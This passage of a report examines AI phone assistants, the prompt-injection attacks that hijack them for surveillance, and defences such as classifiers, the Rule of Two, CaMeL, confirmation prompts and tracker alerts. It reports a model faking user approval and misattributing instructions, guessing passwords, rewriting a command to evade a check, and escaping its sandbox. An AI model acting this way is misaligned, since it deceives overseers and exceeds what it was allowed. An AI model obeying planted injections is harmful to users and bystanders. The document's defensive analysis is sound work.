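Permission can be limited to one use or one session. Android's "ask every time" option does this, and it suits the camera, which most people want an assistant to use only occasionally. It works badly for capabilities used often, because people tire of being asked, and it can't work for a summary prepared overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

Access for a limited session is a compromise between access for a single use and permanent access. In OpenClaw's Apple Watch app, the gateway limits voice calls that run on OpenAI's service to 30 minutes, even if the wearer is still talking. The wearer then has to open the app and tap a button to start again, so a forgotten call can't transmit audio from the room all night.

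**Expiry.** Suppose someone uses an assistant's camera on ten days a year. A permanent permission leaves the camera available all year, while one that lapses after a day leaves it available for under 3 per cent of the year. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because planted text can sit in a mailbox and take effect on a day when the camera is available, although the attacker would need luck or patience.

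Expiry also helps when no attacker is involved, such as when a couple share their locations. If the sharing ended every month, they would have to decide whether to renew it, and either of them could let it lapse without switching anything off. This would not solve the problem of coercion, because a controlling partner could use each renewal to apply pressure.

**Named recipients.** An assistant that can send messages, photos or a location only to people on a short list is much less useful to a hijacker. The list has to be separate from the address book, which may well include a former partner. The assistant must not be able to edit the list, or planted text could get it to add a name and then send the data to that person.

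**Reading and sending should require separate permissions.** OpenClaw's *Nodes and media* explains that an operator can let the assistant search text messages without letting it send any. Granting the phone's SMS permission doesn't change the gateway's policy. Keeping sending off removes one way for an outsider to get data out, though a web link may still provide another. It doesn't stop an abusive operator, who can ask the assistant about the messages and read the answer in their own chat.

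**Selected apps.** Restricting what the assistant reads would protect bystanders by keeping their messages out of its context, which restricting what it sends does not do. OpenClaw's *Android app* describes settings for the notifications that a phone forwards to the gateway. The owner can choose which apps to include, set quiet hours and limit the number per minute. Someone who wants to know when a parcel is coming could include the delivery app and leave out WhatsApp, so their friends' WhatsApp messages would not reach the assistant by this route. The rate limit is less useful against surveillance, because most people don't receive even a few messages a minute.

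### The cost to people who rely on their voice

These restrictions burden some people much more than others. A blind person who has messages read aloud needs notification access, which should be off by default according to the test above. Someone who can't hold a phone may want the assistant to answer calls, open the front door and describe who is there. These users may need another person's help to turn on features that others can turn on in seconds.

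Requiring an app to be open on the screen has the same problem. OpenClaw's iPhone app lets people start a voice conversation through Siri, but the phone may have to be unlocked first, and the app has to stay in the foreground while the conversation starts. This rule is one of the better protections against secret use of the camera, but it is an obstacle for someone whose phone is in a bag on the back of a wheelchair.

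Short expiry periods would be worse still. Someone who depends on six permissions would need 2,190 renewals a year if each permission lasted a day, but only about 24 if each lasted 90 days. If a carer has to renew them, the carer also decides whether the person can make a call that evening. Some carers are abusive, so a safeguard that makes people more dependent on them can create the danger it was meant to reduce.

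A fairer approach would keep the same defaults for everyone but make them easy to change by voice during setup. The assistant could describe each capability and who else it affects, then let the user choose a long expiry for the ones they rely on. It could announce each expiry a week ahead, so that nobody first learns of it when they need help. Spoken renewal is less secure than a tap because someone else in the room could give it, but that risk may be worth taking for a capability the person uses every day. The risk is harder to justify for a new recipient or a camera in another room, where approving each action separately offers more protection.

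### Europe opens Android to rival assistants

Decisions about defaults will soon involve more companies. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give competing assistants access to 11 Android features on the same terms as its own services. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law meant to stop the largest platforms from shutting out competitors. The order is binding, but according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), this kind of proceeding does not lead to fines.

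The European Commission wants users to be able to say a rival assistant's name, even with the screen off, and have it order food or book a taxi. These features are now almost exclusive to Gemini. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides the features into four groups and lets Google restrict five of the features to certified assistants.

| Group | Features | Can Google require certification? |
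|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Holding the home button; listening for a spoken wake word | No |
| Context | App data stored on the phone; suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Context | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Functions that apps publish; operating apps on the screen; changing phone settings | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone; models the rival installs; running in the background | No |

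Google has to publish draft terms for the certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment can take up to four weeks. The features are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Support for several assistants listening for different wake words is not due until Android 19, a year later.

Google objected on the day of the decision. It argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them, and that the order gives outside apps "sensitive and powerful device permissions" without that vetting. Apple (2026) had raised similar concerns during the consultation, including accidental audio capture by assistants that listen for a wake word. Apple isn't neutral, since it competes in this market and faces obligations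 under the same law.

The Commission responds that users will have to consent before an assistant they install gets any of the features, that certification covers the sensitive ones, and that EU data protection and product security rules still apply. Google may also take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect Android.

Google is right that more assistants with deep access will mean more targets for injection, and a small developer may have fewer people to defend its assistant. But vetting did not prevent the attacks on Gemini, which already had this access. The Commission's answer is weaker on which features need certification. Its list leaves out live access to the microphone, camera and screen, which is the most useful of the 11 features for surveillance. For that access, a rival only has to meet the same consent and awareness conditions as Google, and the people in front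 of the camera have no part in that consent.

The order also forbids Google from adding friction that makes a rival's access less effective than its own. If Google wanted a rival's microphone access to expire after a day, it would probably have to apply the same limit to Gemini. Every assistant could therefore end up with the same defaults, weak or strong, depending on what Google will accept for its own product.

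Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues instead that the certification gives Google too much control over its competitors. It points out that a condition such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" has no measurable threshold, and that Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant on evidence of serious and immediate harm, even though there is no clear legal standard for that evidence. It also finds the scheme hard to reconcile with a 2025 decision in which the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit from similar access.

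The complaint that the conditions are vague is fair, but testers could partly fix this by publishing how often an assistant follows planted instructions in a shared set of attacks. A good score on known attacks would not guarantee safety against new ones. The power to suspend is easier to justify from the user's point of view. If a maker were as slow to act as xAI was over the Grok leak, a suspension could cut off its assistant's access to other apps in the meantime.

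Google has since appealed to the EU's General Court, according to Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026). Google's much-quoted warning of "irreversible harm" concerned a separate order to share search data, not the Android features. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argued before the final decision that Google's easiest way to comply would be to withdraw Gemini's deep integration from Europe. It also reported that Apple was leaving its new Siri AI out of the EU version of iOS 27. If Google withdrew Gemini's integration, people who depend on hands-free control would lose the most.

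Neither side has said much about people who install an assistant on someone else's phone. From August 2027, an abuser with a few minutes and the passcode could add a legitimate rival assistant, sign it in to an account they control, and consent to microphone and screen access in the victim's place. Certification would not catch this if it examined only the developer's reputation and the model's resistance to prompt injection. Google must consult outside parties on the draft terms in February. Organisations that support abuse survivors could then ask for permissions that expire and for access that the phone's owner can always see.

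## Checks between an instruction and a sensitive action

Once someone has turned a capability on, an attacker can try to use it through planted text. Five kinds of check may come between that text and the action: a classifier that looks for injected instructions, the model's training to ignore them, rules on where data may go, a request for the user's confirmation, and limits that the operating system enforces. The first two work only if they recognise the attack, while the other three can stop an action even if the attack goes undetected.

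### Looking for the planted text

Anthropic runs injection classifiers, which it calls probes, in many of its products. They inspect whatever a tool returns, such as a fetched email, before the model acts on it. A setting called auto mode adds another classifier that examines the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones, so an attacker has to get past both checks.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, gives results with and without the probes. In coding tests against a strong automated attacker, the probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 91 to 18 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and from 19 to 16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.

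Classifiers can miss text that doesn't resemble an attack, such as an ordinary-looking message from a former partner. Brodt and colleagues also describe ways to hide instructions from people or filters while keeping them readable to the model. A classifier that examines the assistant's outgoing tool calls can still catch a suspicious action even if the message looked harmless.

### Training the model to ignore it

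Companies also train models to disregard instructions in outside content and to refuse harmful requests. Refusals offer limited protection against surveillance. Brodt and colleagues point out that an attacker has to overcome them only when the planted text asks for something the model would normally refuse. Assistants routinely join meetings and look up locations, so an attacker may only need to get the text into the model's context.

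Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built a benchmark to measure how often models follow planted instructions. It worked with model developers and with British and American government bodies that test AI. The benchmark has 37 scenarios, including theft of private data. Its 1,804 attacks come from public competitions and were chosen because they worked on several models. The table gives results on this benchmark and three other tests, taken from Anthropic's system card. In two of those three, Gray Swan had trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the test.

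| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Success without injection classifiers | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% | – |
| Trained attacker, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 57% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios | 13% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios |
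| Trained attacker, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | 91% of attempts; 40 of 40 scenarios | 18% of attempts; 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Trained attacker, operating a screen | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Attacks written against an older model, browsing | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 per scenario | 2.6% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios | None (auto mode) |

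Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 9.2 per cent for the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most of the others. Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

With the probes on, about seven in eight coding attacks on Fable 5.1 failed, but with repeated attempts the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The second figure matters more for someone in hiding, because a single leak could expose them.

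OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent for resisting direct injection and 97.13 per cent for resisting indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the second score meant that each planted message had a 2.87 per cent chance of success, and attempts were independent, 30 nightly messages would have a 58 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts were roughly independent on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Opus 5's attack success rate of 0.4 per cent for one attempt would imply 5.8 per cent after 15 independent attempts, and the measured rate was 4.8 per cent.

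The results also depend heavily on the attacker. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test failed, even without safeguards. By September, the trained attacker succeeded in every coding scenario against the newer Opus 5. The trend was the opposite when models operated a screen. Attackers had a 78.6 per cent chance of breaking Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards, but they broke Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios.

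New attacks can also show that an older result was too favourable. The Decoder reported an earlier Gray Swan result of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, less than half the September figure. By September, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report, but it had also changed how it ran the test.

One safeguard can weaken another. When a separate classifier detects that a request to Fable 5.1 may involve hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded only on requests passed to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

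Anthropic considers its trained attackers unrealistically strong, because real attackers don't know the setup they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a fair point about strangers, but a former partner may know the setup and can test attacks on their own account before sending any.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that this gives misleading results, because a real attacker can study the defence and adapt the attack to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injection and against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

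The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although success rates had been near zero in most of the defences' original evaluations. One defence marks part of the text to help the model keep to the user's task, and another repeats the user's request after the outside text as a reminder. Old attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Google uses a similar reminder in Gemini, alongside other measures.

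Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested each defence separately, so their results don't show that an ordinary stalker could get past several layers in a commercial product. They do show that a defence that stops most known attacks may still fail against others, which is why some designers prefer rules that still work when the model has been fooled.

### Limiting what the assistant can combine

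Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without, at a minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check provided by the developer. The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers changes as well as communication. Covering changes helps against surveillance because turning on automatic call answering changes a setting without sending any data.

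In the Zoom attack, Gemini had all three properties: it could read an outsider's invitation, open an app with camera access, and join a call. Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could work without access to private data, but it would then be useless for managing a real inbox. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting recipients is the most promising option against a watcher, because the watcher may well be someone the user once listed as a close friend.

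An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then disable outside communication before opening the user's files. The switch has to be one-way, or text from the web could make the agent send out what it found in the files.

Meta acknowledges that some popular uses don't fit the rule, such as background tasks that run when nobody is available to approve anything. An assistant that follows the rule can still give false answers, and a user may approve an action without reading the warning.

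### A rule for a stranger's invitation

A phone assistant usually needs all three properties, so a practical rule has to apply to individual actions. Nassi and colleagues suggest a rule that would stop an assistant from starting other agents or updating its memory of the user after it has used a tool that brings in outside data.

Under a simple flow rule, for example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's invitation needs approval to open the camera or send data to a new recipient. The table applies this rule and also requires approval before the assistant creates any standing access.

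| Next action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read out today's events | Allowed | It sends nothing to anyone else |
| Set a timer | Allowed | It reveals nothing |
| Open the meeting link in the invitation | Needs approval | It could start the camera and would reveal the phone's IP address |
| Send tomorrow's plans to the invitation's sender | Needs approval | The recipient is new |
| Message someone the user has already approved | Allowed | The recipient is not new |
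| Create a forwarding rule, scheduled task or memory | Needs approval | It could affect later conversations |

The rule applies equally to a dentist and a stalker, so the software doesn't have to decide whether the invitation is malicious, and cleverer wording doesn't help the attacker. But if the user had already approved the person spying on them, the rule would not stop an assistant from messaging that person.

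The restriction has to last as long as the invitation's text stays in the context. If it ended with the assistant's next answer, an attacker could plant an instruction that takes effect later, as in the Zoom attack. The restriction also has to cover more than messages. Nassi and colleagues warn that someone could hide instructions in the name of a fake restaurant on a map, where any assistant searching for restaurants might read them.

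A rule this broad would produce many unnecessary questions, because most calendars and inboxes contain text from other people. For example, if the user checks the day's events and then asks for a video call with their mother, the assistant has to ask them to approve the call they just requested.

### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids many of these questions by tracking each piece of data separately. In the example of the video call, it would work as follows:

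1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the events, summarise them, find the mother's number, start the call.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source.
3. A second model, which cannot call any tools, summarises the events.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy on what that data may be used for.

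The mother's number comes from the address book and the user chose the contact, so the assistant can place the call without asking again. The invitation can distort the summary, but it can't add a call to a stranger, for the same reason as in the plan-then-execute design.

If the user instead says "join my next meeting", the link comes from the invitation and is labeled that way, so the policy can require the user's approval. It would be hard to avoid asking here, since the user does want to open a link that someone else supplied.

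*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the systems a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't stop an assistant from sending private data in a believable message. CaMeL can block that message because it checks where the contents came from. It also requires no changes to the model. But its programs use a restricted form of Python, which makes it difficult to prove in advance where information might go.

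Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That reduction seems acceptable for an assistant with access to a camera and years of messages.

The loss could be greater for open-ended requests such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", where the assistant can't plan its steps without first reading the messages. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a carelessly written policy could allow the transfer that CaMeL is meant to stop.

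### What makes a confirmation work

Both the Rule of Two and CaMeL may leave the hardest cases to the user, so the wording of the approval request matters. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

A confirmation prompt should name the action and the recipient and set a time limit. For example, "Send live video from this phone's front camera to an unknown person for up to ten minutes?" is a better prompt than "Open Zoom?" The call should then end after ten minutes unless the user renews it. Before the assistant sends a message, the user also has to be able to see all of it. In the WhatsApp demonstration described earlier, the stolen data was in a part of the text box that the user could not see.

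**The model should not write the confirmation question or report the user's answer.** While monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model had satisfied a safeguard requiring the user's explicit approval for a deletion by quoting words the user had never written. In another case, which auto mode blocked, the user had said only "post", but Fable 5.1 gave another agent a detailed instruction and presented it as coming directly from the user.

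Fable 5.1 got around restrictions like this in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the cases Anthropic describes did not involve an attacker. But an attacker could plant text instructing a model to do the same thing. Ordinary software, rather than the model, therefore has to display the question and receive the tap, fingerprint or PIN.

**A vague "yes" should not count as approval.** In the 2026 Gemini study, an ordinary reply served as approval for an action the user didn't know about. A spoken answer may also come from a visitor or a television. People who can't use a screen still need a spoken option, so the phone could read out the full question and ask them to repeat the important part, such as "video call to Sam". Software that handles only this exchange should check the answer, so that a "yes" meant for another question can't approve the call.

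**People often don't read what they approve.** Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. In the study's online survey, 3 per cent of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed a long list of permissions at installation. Its current prompts are shorter and appear when an app needs access, so people may read them more often.

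In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored 70 per cent of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users ignored 33 per cent. The gap suggests that a warning's design may matter, although the two browsers also had different users. The study did not involve AI assistants, but it gives reason to doubt that a confirmation prompt will stop most attacks.

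Asking users for approval less often would probably help. An assistant that asks ten times a day asks 3,650 times a year, and if only one of those requests comes from an attacker, the user may approve it out of habit. CaMeL's more precise tracking is useful partly because it leaves users fewer requests to answer. OpenAI also warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less protected products.

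Even a user who reviews an action carefully may refuse it too late to protect private data. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent from sending a message doesn't undo its reading of sensitive records or prevent it from revealing them in another way. If a hijacked assistant has already searched someone's messages for an address and the user refuses to let it send an email, the address stays in the assistant's context, and the assistant could still include it in a later web request.

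### Limits in the operating system

The operating system can stop an action after every other check has failed. If the phone's owner has refused an app access to the camera, planted text can't make the phone grant it. OpenAI advises putting such controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. It also says a model's review should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

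The main weakness, as the Zoom attack showed, is that an app has the same permissions however it was opened. A phone could fix this by recording when an assistant has opened an app, then withholding the camera and microphone until the user taps the screen. This would stop a hijacked assistant from using Zoom's permissions, and people who open Zoom themselves would not be affected. Users who can't tap would need the spoken confirmation described above.

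A sign-in page is a weaker barrier. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, but no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess or find one in every task. Anthropic traced the behaviour partly to training exercises that had accidentally rewarded it, and removed those exercises from future training. Until such behaviour is rare, an app that holds location history or camera footage shouldn't rely on a guessable PIN that an assistant can type. A fingerprint, or a PIN pad that only a person can operate, would be safer.

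Checks that look for particular commands can also fail. In one case from Anthropic's monitoring, a faulty security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's commands of a certain type, and the model rewrote one so that the check would not recognise it. Auto mode blocked the rewritten command. Stronger barriers, such as sandboxes, can also have flaws. During an outside company's test, Fable 5.1 retrieved files from outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials. The company has since fixed the flaw.

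Stopping the assistant may not stop what it has started. OpenAI distinguishes between ending an agent's task and revoking its access, because another service may still hold a valid token. Likewise, closing Gemini might not end a Zoom call it had opened. An emergency stop on a phone should also end calls, uploads and scheduled tasks the assistant began.

### Nobody asks the bystander

The account holder makes any decision these checks require. Suppose the invitation's instructions call for the camera to be used, and the phone displays a clear prompt with the recipient's name and a ten-minute limit. The account holder recognises the name and agrees. A flatmate on the sofa behind them can then be filmed without having consented, even though every check worked as designed.

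Messages raise the same problem. The Rule of Two treats Lisa's emails as the account holder's private data, even though Lisa wrote them. CaMeL's labels could support a stricter policy, such as allowing a message to go only to people already in the conversation. That would protect Lisa without asking her anything, but the account holder could still approve an exception without consulting her.

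## Warning the people being watched and helping them regain control

The flatmate on the sofa doesn't take part in the confirmation, so their protection depends on noticing the camera and being able to do something about it. Lisa is even less likely to notice, because an assistant may be searching her emails in another city, where she couldn't see a light or hear a tone.

### Lights, icons and tones

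Most recording signals face the person who is using the device.

| Signal | Who can perceive it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Light on smart glasses | People in front of the wearer | Who receives the pictures |
| Pulsing green light on an Echo speaker | People who can see the speaker | Who is listening |
| Camera or microphone icon on a phone | People who can see the screen | Who receives the pictures or sound |
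| Spoken notice at the start of a call | The person who answers | What happens to the recording or transcript |
| Activity log | The account holder, afterwards | Which bystanders the assistant saw, heard or read about |

People often miss such signals. In *Somebody's Watching Me?*, Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested whether people notice the light beside a laptop's webcam. Fewer than half of the participants noticed it while working on the computer, and hardly any did while working on paper. Bystanders are more like the second group because they are usually busy with something other than the device.

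People being watched also have to understand what a warning signal means, but the camera icon on a phone looks the same whether the call is to a grandparent or a stalker.

A bystander who notices the call can leave, turn the phone over, or ask its owner to end the call. Asking could be dangerous if the owner is the one watching, but if an outsider has hijacked the assistant, the owner may be just as surprised as the bystander.

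### How a phone detects a tracker

Bluetooth trackers, such as Apple's AirTag, are the closest precedent for warning someone who isn't the customer. A tag regularly broadcasts a short signal. Strangers' phones pick up the signal and report the tag's location to a network, where the owner can look it up. This helps people find lost keys, but it also lets an abuser follow someone by slipping a tag into their bag.

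Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, set out a joint Apple–Google specification for tags that phones can detect. Together with Apple's *Detect unwanted trackers* and Google's *Find unknown trackers*, it explains the process:

1. After more than 30 minutes away from its owner's devices, the tag marks its broadcasts as "separated".
2. A separated tag keeps the same Bluetooth address for 24 hours. Near its owner, it changes address every 15 minutes. The longer interval lets another person's phone recognise the tag from one place to the next.
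3. The phone compares the times and places at which it has detected the tag. On Android, this record is encrypted and stays on the phone.
4. If the tag appears to be travelling with the phone and belongs to someone else, the phone displays an alert.
5. The person can make the tag play a sound, look up partial details of its owner and follow instructions for disabling it.

The details include the last four digits of the owner's phone number or a partly hidden email address. These may be enough for someone to recognise an ex-partner, but they don't reveal a stranger's full contact details. According to Google, playing the sound doesn't notify the owner.

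A separated tag must also make a sound without any command from a phone, which gives some protection to people who don't have a smartphone. But a tag that relies on a motion detector may wait between 8 and 24 hours before it starts checking for movement. A car seat can also muffle the sound, and a deaf person may not hear it.

The phone's owner doesn't have to buy anything or install an app, but on an iPhone the alerts work only if Bluetooth, Location Services, Find My iPhone and tracking notifications are on. An abuser who can unlock the phone could switch any of them off.

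The joint specification has not yet become a formal internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has a working group on the subject. The group's charter, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, set July 2025 as the date for submitting a protocol. In April 2026 the IETF listed both of the group's technical drafts as expired, and only its analysis of threats was still active.

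### Late, missed and false alerts

An alert may arrive after the abuser has already learned the victim's address. Mishra, Noubir and colleagues write in *AirCatch* (2026) that existing defences can be slow when people are on the move or in crowded places, and often don't work across different makers' products.

*DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), the working group's analysis, includes composite cases based on reports from the field. In one, a parent called Mango has fled to a flat two towns away from an abusive ex-partner. They meet at a playground so Mango can see the children, and Mango is careful to hide which bus they use. The ex-partner plants a tag on a child and two days later is pounding on Mango's door. Under the joint specification, a tag may not mark itself as separated for the first 30 minutes away from its owner. If Mango got home 25 minutes after the ex-partner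 left the playground, the tag could have reached the flat before any phone could give an alert.

An earlier test found long delays in detecting AirTags. *AirGuard* (2022), which introduced an Android app for finding the tags, compared the app with the iPhone's own alerts. The iPhone took an hour and three-quarters to warn about a tag in a pocket, took more than four hours for one in a backpack, and never warned about one in a car. The app found the tags in the pocket and backpack in about half an hour and the one in the car in just over four hours. The comparison involved only three tags, and both Apple and Google have updated their systems since.

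The design itself causes some of the missed alerts. Phones give no alert while a tag is near its owner, since otherwise every family car trip could produce a warning about the driver's keys. But this means people who live with their abuser get the least protection, because a tag hidden in a shared car spends much of its time near the person who put it there.

An abuser can also sign in to the victim's account and track the victim's own tag. The victim's phone then gives no warning, because the tag belongs to the person carrying it.

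A skilled attacker may modify a tracking tag so that phones no longer recognise it as the same device. Mishra and colleagues therefore identify tags by small errors in their radio frequency, which come from the hardware and are harder to change. Their receiver costs about $10 and gave no false alarms in tests, including at an airport. It would still work less well on a tag that rarely transmits.

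False alerts can come from a borrowed bag, a travelling companion's keys, or a fellow train passenger who has switched off Bluetooth. *AirGuard* produced none in its evaluation, but neither Apple's nor Google's help page gives a false-alert rate. Ledvina and colleagues warn that false alerts can frighten people or teach them to ignore real ones. Delano and colleagues suggest letting users set how sensitive the alerts are, since someone who has just left a violent partner may accept more false alerts than a daily commuter would.

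### Why a phone can't detect someone else's assistant

Delano and colleagues say their analysis probably doesn't apply to monitoring apps, connected cars or cloud accounts. It probably doesn't apply to an assistant that searches a mailbox either. A tracking tag must stay near the victim and keep broadcasting to be useful to its owner, so the victim's phone can detect it. The assistant, however, runs on a company's servers or the recipient's device and sends nothing to Lisa's phone.

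Glasses, speakers and phones are a partial exception, because they are in the same room as the people they record. Their makers could agree on a Bluetooth signal meaning that a camera or microphone is on, which a visitor's phone could display. On a crowded train, this would produce constant alerts. Copying the trackers' "separated" rule might reduce them, because the phone would warn only when someone elsewhere was receiving the pictures, but it would still warn about every ordinary video call.

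For messages, the warning would have to come from the service that carries them. WhatsApp, for example, could label group members who have connected an assistant, so Ana's 11 friends would know before they wrote anything. The label would work for assistants that connect openly, but the service might not detect one that reads the app's screen. The label could also put Ana at risk, because a hostile group member would learn that she has an assistant to attack.

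Some features of tracker alerts would still be useful. People get the alerts without becoming customers of the tag's maker, and they can learn something about who is responsible and switch the tag off. Lisa can do none of this with an assistant that reads her emails. Her mail provider could let her mark messages as off limits to assistants, but it could enforce this only in products it controls.

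### Finding and ending access

An account holder can remove an intruder's access, but first has to find it among forwarding rules, scheduled tasks, altered memories and linked devices.

Apple's Safety Check, an iPhone feature introduced in 2022, combines many of these controls. Its Emergency Reset option stops sharing with all people and apps at once, resets app permissions, and helps the user sign out other devices and change their Apple password. Manage Sharing & Access lets the user review people, apps and devices individually, so they can keep sharing with a sister but not a former partner. A Quick Exit button lets the user close Safety Check quickly if someone walks in.

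After the Zoom attack, an Emergency Reset on an iPhone would make Zoom ask for permission again before using the camera. It would not delete a planted memory from an assistant or a forwarding rule from Gmail, because companies other than Apple store those on their own servers.

AI assistants let users review connected apps, saved memories and scheduled tasks, but usually on separate pages. They don't appear to offer a single page that lists every form of ongoing access to a user's information. Such a page could show who has each form of access, when it began and when someone last used it. It could also show whether the user asked for the access or the assistant created it after reading outside content. Users could then easily spot a forwarding rule that appeared seconds after the assistant summarised an unfamiliar email.

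The page should let the user end each item immediately and restore it if they made a mistake. People may be more willing to remove a suspicious connection if they know they can get it back. The user also needs to know what data has already left the account.

### A log that an intruder can't erase

Such a record can easily disappear. For example, Google says Android phones delete tracker alerts after 48 hours, or immediately if someone turns the feature off. A person who receives an alert on Friday evening and sees a support worker on Monday will no longer have it to show unless they took a screenshot.

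Delano and colleagues want logs that nobody can easily edit, partly so that an abuser can't erase the evidence and then tell the victim they imagined it. They propose recording which account viewed a tag's location and when. A similar log could record that an assistant opened Zoom at 7.04 pm after reading a particular invitation. The assistant should have no tool for changing or deleting these entries, because otherwise planted text could make it erase the evidence of what it did.

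A permanent log of the assistant's activity can also endanger the person it is meant to protect. If it included every request, an abuser who knew the password could find the victim's search for a refuge. Recording only actions and recipients, not the user's questions, would reveal less, but a single call to a helpline could still show that the victim was seeking help. Letting users hide individual entries would solve this, but an intruder could then hide evidence of the spying.

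It also matters where people can read the log. In another of the composite cases, Lime's partner works in technology and insists on checking Lime's phone, so Lime can't safely install a scanning app or receive an alert there. Delano and colleagues suggest that Lime might benefit from reading recent alerts on another device. But an abuser with the account password could read them too, so the researchers also want to limit what an account reveals through its website.

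### When ending access is dangerous

Ending surveillance can reveal to the abuser that the victim has discovered it, for example when a shared location disappears or a nightly summary stops arriving. The abuser may respond with violence, destroy evidence or switch to a method that is harder to find.

In its advice on trackers, Apple tells people to consider their safety before making changes and to take a screenshot of the tag's details before disabling it. Google says people can leave a tracker on if turning it off might be unsafe. It also warns that turning off some trackers resets them and unlinks them from their owner, so the police can no longer get the owner's details from them.

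A victim who waits too long to contact the police could lose the proof of who owned a tag. Ledvina and colleagues recommend that, if an abuser removes the tag from their account, the company keep the ownership record for at least 25 days and then delete it.

Android users can also stop their phone from reporting a compatible tag's location for up to 24 hours, a feature Google announced in *New features in Android to help you stay safe* (2024). This doesn't guarantee privacy, because other people's phones may still report the location, but the user can undo the pause and the tag stays linked to its owner.

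An assistant's recovery page could follow the same approach. Opening it should not notify anyone. The user could save a copy of the suspicious rule, memory or message, see who would notice its removal, and choose when to remove it. Someone planning to leave on Thursday might keep sharing their location until they are safely out of the house, then stop before travelling to the new address.

Security warnings need similar care because a notice that someone has tried to hijack the assistant may appear on a phone or family tablet that the abuser reads. The account holder could choose another address for these notices in advance, but an abuser who manages the account could choose the address instead.

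### How specialist clinics work

Specialist technology clinics help survivors find and stop digital abuse without increasing the danger. Prakash and colleagues, two of whom work directly with survivors, describe advice that differs from the usual response to a hacked account. Survivors may need to use a safe device first, such as a library computer or one on loan from a clinic, and to collect evidence discreetly. In some cases, they keep using a compromised phone or account only to collect that evidence. They also need a plan for how the abuser might react before they change anything.

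"Safe" needs checking too, because an abuser can track someone through a phone they have lent them.

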